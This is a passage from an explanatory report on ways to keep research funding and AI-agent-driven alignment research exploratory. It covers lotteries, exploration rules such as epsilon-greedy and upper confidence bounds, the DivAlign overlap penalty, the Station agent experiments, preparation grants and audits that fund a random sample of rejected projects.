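A draw among the top 30% therefore looks like a reasonable compromise, while a draw among the top 60% gives up more than half of what reviewers can contribute. The Swiss National Science Foundation (SNSF) uses chance much more sparingly. Under the SNSF's *Evaluation procedure*, a statistical model ranks proposals, allowing for random variation in panel members' scores. If the funding line falls within a group of proposals of equal quality, the committee may draw lots among them or fund none of them. Drawing lots this way sacrifices almost no merit, but it helps only proposals that were already close to being funded.

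Partial lotteries also rely on a quality threshold, which AI writing tools may be weakening. *When AI turns grant evaluation into a lottery* examines the European Union's Marie Skłodowska-Curie postdoctoral fellowships, where about 5% of proposals now score below the 70% quality threshold, down from about 20%. If a funder drew lots among all proposals above such a threshold, reviewers would have almost no influence on the result.

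A funding lottery can't add variety that is missing from the proposals submitted, and those may also be getting less varied. Northwestern University's *Chatbots are changing who wins research grants, study finds* (2026) reports that proposals written with more help from language models were more similar to work that agencies had recently funded.

### Drawing lots before anyone writes a proposal

A German foundation for innovation in higher education moved the lottery to the start of its selection process. In 2024 it received 6,033 expressions of interest, each no longer than 1,500 characters, and randomly selected 500 applicants to write full proposals. Reviewers then chose 152 projects.

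Luebber, Krach and colleagues (2025), in *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation*, estimated that holding a lottery before review cost applicants, reviewers and staff €4.2 million in working time, compared with €13.1 million for ordinary review. The second figure is hypothetical and depends on the hours applicants reported and how likely they said they would have been to submit a full proposal without the lottery. Applicants were evenly split on which system they preferred, and most expected ordinary review to fund better projects.

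The foundation dropped 5,292 eligible ideas without judging any of them, which is far more drastic than CRANE's AI triage. But a funder with too many applications to read could consider an early random draw instead of an AI score, especially if it doesn't know what its AI system tends to undervalue.

### A reserved share for exploration

A funder or laboratory that makes many decisions over time can also reserve some resources for directions that don't currently look best. The simplest way to do this is the epsilon-greedy rule, which picks a direction at random with a small probability $\varepsilon$ and otherwise picks the one with the highest average result so far.

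Suppose an AI laboratory has made 100 attempts in three directions, with success rates of 0.50, 0.45 and 0.30. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, about ten of the next 100 attempts will go to randomly chosen directions. If the rates are accurate, this reduces the expected number of successes by less than one. The rule is easy to check, but it ignores how much the laboratory already knows about each direction.

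An upper-confidence-bound score takes this into account by adding a bonus for uncertainty:

$$\mathrm{score}_i=\bar{x}_i+c\sqrt{\frac{\ln t}{n_i}}$$

Here $\bar{x}_i$ is the average result in direction $i$, $n_i$ is the number of attempts there, and $t$ is the total number of attempts. The constant $c$ sets how strongly the rule favours exploration. With $c=1$, the laboratory gets these scores:

| Direction | Attempts | Average result | Bonus | Score |
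|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.78 |
| B | 30 | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.84 |
| C | 10 | 0.30 | 0.68 | 0.98 |

The rule picks C, although C has the lowest average. This is defensible because a direction with a true success rate of 0.50 has a 17% chance of producing three or fewer successes in ten attempts. If C's average stays at 0.30, its score falls below B's after six more attempts. Those six attempts would yield about 1.2 fewer expected successes than six attempts at A, but they help check whether C had been unlucky.

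Research grants fit these models badly. If a project takes four years, a funder that sets a budget every year will make several more decisions before it learns anything from the first. Results are also noisy, and funders have few comparable projects. A funder would need over 400 projects in each of two directions to reliably tell a 10% success rate from a 5% one. By then the success rates would probably have changed, as researchers solved the easier problems or invented better tools.

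The rules are also designed to produce a high total, while science often benefits most from a few exceptional results. A direction with a poor average could be the best to fund if it occasionally produces a breakthrough.

Automated alignment researchers fit the models much better, because they can try a method and get a score in half an hour. But the rule can only choose among directions that someone has listed and can score, so a laboratory would have to separately reserve people and computing time for conceptual questions.

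### Judging the whole set

A reserved share doesn't prevent ten researchers from exploring the same new idea. *Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization* presents DivAlign, a system that suggests one direction to each researcher in a community while trying to reduce overlap between the suggestions.

DivAlign first uses a language model to build a profile of each researcher from up to 15 papers. The model proposes five directions for that person and rates each one on whether they could carry it out, understand the literature critically and learn something new. The average of the three ratings is the direction's fit, $A$. The system then chooses one direction at a time, always taking the researcher and direction with the highest value of

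$$A-\lambda\rho$$

where $\rho$ is the direction's similarity to the closest one already chosen, and $\lambda$, normally 0.2, sets the size of the penalty. A direction with a fit of 0.80 and a similarity of 0.70 gets 0.66. One with a fit of 0.77 and a similarity of 0.40 gets 0.69, so DivAlign prefers it. A grant panel could use the same rule by replacing fit with its score for each proposal.

The developers tested DivAlign on 95 AI researchers in five subfields. Compared with giving each researcher their best-fitting direction, it lowered the average similarity between each suggestion and its nearest neighbour from 0.663 to 0.608. Average fit hardly changed, from 0.774 to 0.773. A stronger language model made the suggestions more alike, so better models alone may not solve the problem.

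The measured loss of fit is tiny, but the measure may be unreliable. When the developers had a second model rate the same five candidates for each researcher, its top choice matched the first model's in only 31% of cases, compared with the 20% expected by chance. If the ratings carry so little information, a system can swap one candidate for another with no apparent loss of fit.

In a blind test, 16 AI researchers made 64 comparisons between sets of five research directions. They more often preferred DivAlign's sets for breadth, distinctness and quality, though nobody carried out the suggested research. The alternative was a simpler system that was given only each researcher's biography and paper titles, so the test can't separate the effect of the overlap penalty from that of better profiles.

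DivAlign needs only three language model calls per researcher. Its main weakness as a safeguard is that it measures similarity between descriptions. Two alignment techniques can sound very different and still fail for the same reason, as many in Dung and Mai's table do. An alignment funder would do better to penalize shared assumptions, although someone would first have to identify them.

### Asking agents to question shared assumptions

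Station, a simulated research community of AI agents, includes a prompt meant to protect exploration. Its six agents, which run on models from three companies, choose their own directions, run experiments, and publish papers for one another. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (Du and Chung, 2026) adds two mechanisms to keep the agents from drifting towards easy questions when they have no score to guide them.

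A supervisor agent holds the others to their chosen direction for at least 60 steps but is not allowed to suggest directions itself. Every 50 steps, each agent also has to review its own work as an outside human expert would, using one of 11 prompts that the system picks. With the diversity prompt, the agent is asked to name up to three assumptions that everyone is relying on without question, then challenge at least one by experiment.

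Du and Chung gave AI agents the main questions from three recent machine-learning papers, withheld the results, and measured how many of the findings the agents rediscovered. The agent system Station rediscovered 62.7% on average. Two other systems with similar experiment time rediscovered between 14.4% and 20.6%, depending on the system and the model. Some of the models may have seen the original papers in training, but the other systems used those models too.

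Du and Chung also ran Station without the supervisor and the reviews on one of the three questions, and recovery fell from 75.8% to 57.9%. This comparison used three runs of each version and removed the supervisor and all the reviews together, so it can't show whether the prompt about assumptions helped. The prompt probably played a small part, because only about eight of the 92 reviews they analysed would have used it if the system picked prompts evenly.

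Most of the benefit may have come from persistence. After 72% of the reviews, agents ran experiments that deepened or checked their existing direction. This helps keep them from abandoning a difficult question too early, which is a different problem from everyone working on the same question. Running the agents longer helped very little, since they had already recovered 61.2% of the findings across the three papers a third of the way through.

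Persistence also doesn't give agents research taste. An author of one of the original papers rated 24 agent proposals that went beyond the paper's findings and gave three quarters of them 1 or 2 out of 5 because they focused on minor details.

In another experiment, closer to alignment research, Du and Chung asked the agents to study subliminal learning, in which one model passes a trait to another through seemingly unrelated training data. The agents found that the trait transferred best when the trainable add-on to the second model was medium-sized, and human researchers independently reported the same pattern. Later work found that the pattern disappears with enough data and a learning rate tuned to each size. The agents and the human researchers had apparently made the same unexamined choice, so their agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed.

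### Small grants for questions that are not ready

None of these methods helps with questions that lack data, a measure or a partner, because nobody can yet write a competitive proposal about them. Trattner and LaRosa propose small preparation grants for such questions. Funders would judge these grants by how much uncertainty the preparation would resolve, so a grant that showed a project to be impossible could still count as a success.

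Suppose a full project costs £500,000 and only one in five unready questions is workable. A funder that backed five of them without testing any first would spend £2.5 million to get one useful project. If it first spent £25,000 testing each question, it would spend £625,000 in total, with £125,000 going to the tests and £500,000 to the project for the one that passed. The saving depends on the tests showing which questions are workable, and a year of preparation that ends with a request for another year does little to show that.

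The evidence for these grants is indirect. Trattner and LaRosa cite a 2018 study of early-career researchers in the Netherlands whose review scores were nearly identical but fell on either side of a funding cut-off. Over the next eight years, the narrow winners received more than twice as much further funding as the narrow losers. Better research results did not explain the gap, which arose partly because the losers were less likely to apply again. This suggests that early money affects who can compete later, but it doesn't show that a much smaller grant, for preparation alone, would have the same effect.

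Some existing schemes come close to protecting exploration. The British Academy's small grants, for example, can pay for planning and development, but assessors still check whether the method is feasible. That could exclude a researcher who needs the money to find a method.

### Auditing the ranker

Funders could also measure what a ranking loses by funding a random sample of the projects it rejected and comparing their results with those of the projects it selected. They can't learn this from ordinary records, because a rejected project usually produces no results.

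Let $a$ be the share of applications that a funder supports, $g_F$ the share of funded projects that succeed, and $g_R$ the share of rejected projects that would have succeeded. The share of good projects that the ranker missed is

$$\frac{(1-a)\,g_R}{a\,g_F+(1-a)\,g_R}$$

The funder knows $a$ and can eventually observe $g_F$, but not $g_R$. If it supports 20% of applications and 30% of those succeed, the ranker could be excellent or useless:

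| Rejected projects that would have succeeded | Good projects the ranker missed |
|---|---|
| 1% | 12% |
| 10% | 57% |
| 30% | 80% |

The funder's records would look the same in all three cases. In the last one, the ranker does no better than chance.

Other methods give only part of the answer. Funders can track rejected projects that find money elsewhere, but these don't represent the rest because another funder chose them, perhaps using similar criteria. Comparing a model's decisions with those of past panels shows only whether they agree. CRANE has promised to reassess all its applications, which could show how many of the AI system's rejections people would reverse, but not how the rejected research would have turned out.

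An audit needs a fairly large sample. If 10% of rejected projects would have succeeded, a sample of ten would contain no successes 35% of the time, and a sample of 30 only 4% of the time. At CRANE's limit of £50,000 per project, 30 grants would cost £1.5 million, more than twice the budget of the whole call. Small funders would have to share an audit or combine several years of results. The people who judge the results should not know which projects the ranker had rejected.

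The Volkswagen trial was partly an audit of this kind, because the lottery drum included projects that the jury had passed over. But the drum excluded everything the jury considered unfundable, so the trial can't show whether any of those projects were wrongly rejected.

Slides by Stafford (2026), of the Research on Research Institute, describe a cheaper experiment, led by UKRI, that tests whether agency staff can predict which proposals are least likely to succeed, without changing any decisions. The results would be useful to funders before they adopt Thelwall and colleagues' suggestion of using AI for quick rejections. If success means winning the competition, though, the experiment won't test whether the reviewers' decisions that staff are trying to predict were right.

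### Applying the safeguards to alignment research

The best safeguard for an alignment funder depends on the stage at which the funder rejects most proposals. A lottery among UK AISI's 101 shortlisted applicants could have helped at most the 41 it turned down at that stage, but UK AISI had already rejected about 700 at the initial assessment. An audit of the initial assessment would cover many more rejected proposals that might have been worth funding. Thirty pilot grants of £50,000 would use about 6% of the £27 million fund, though a pilot might be too short to show whether an idea was good.

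A lottery might still reduce the quality of funded work less for alignment funders than for most others. In the *TASTE* study, experienced safety researchers agreed on ordinary pairs of proposals about as often as expected by chance, so carefully ranking close cases may add very little. The same disagreement makes an audit harder, because judges would also have to agree on which finished projects were valuable.

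A laboratory that uses AI agents can run some of these safeguards much more quickly. It could test 100 randomly chosen methods that an agent had proposed and then discarded. At half an hour each, the tests would take 50 hours on one chip. The laboratory could then compare the scores with those of the methods the agent kept and learn within days how good the agent's judgment was.

The evidence for the different steps comes from quite different places:

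| Step | Where the evidence comes from |
|---|---|
| Give agents distinct starting directions or a novelty filter | Alignment experiments, with mixed results |
| Make agents commit to a direction and review it | Machine-learning research, including one run on subliminal learning |
| Penalize overlap between suggested directions | Suggestions to AI researchers that nobody carried out |
| Draw lots among fundable proposals | Grants in the humanities, social sciences, natural sciences and engineering |
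| Fund preparation for unready questions | A proposal, with indirect support from Dutch grants |
| Fund a random sample of rejected projects | The Volkswagen trial, for fundable projects only |
| Reserve a share using an exploration rule | Mathematical models of repeated choices |

A laboratory could start with the audit of discarded methods and a fixed share of computing time for little-tried directions, since both cost little and are easy to reverse. Neither would reveal much about conceptual questions, because an agent's discarded ideas on those questions have no scores to compare. The laboratory would have to pay people to develop a sample of those ideas for a few months, then ask researchers who had not seen the agent's ranking to judge the results.
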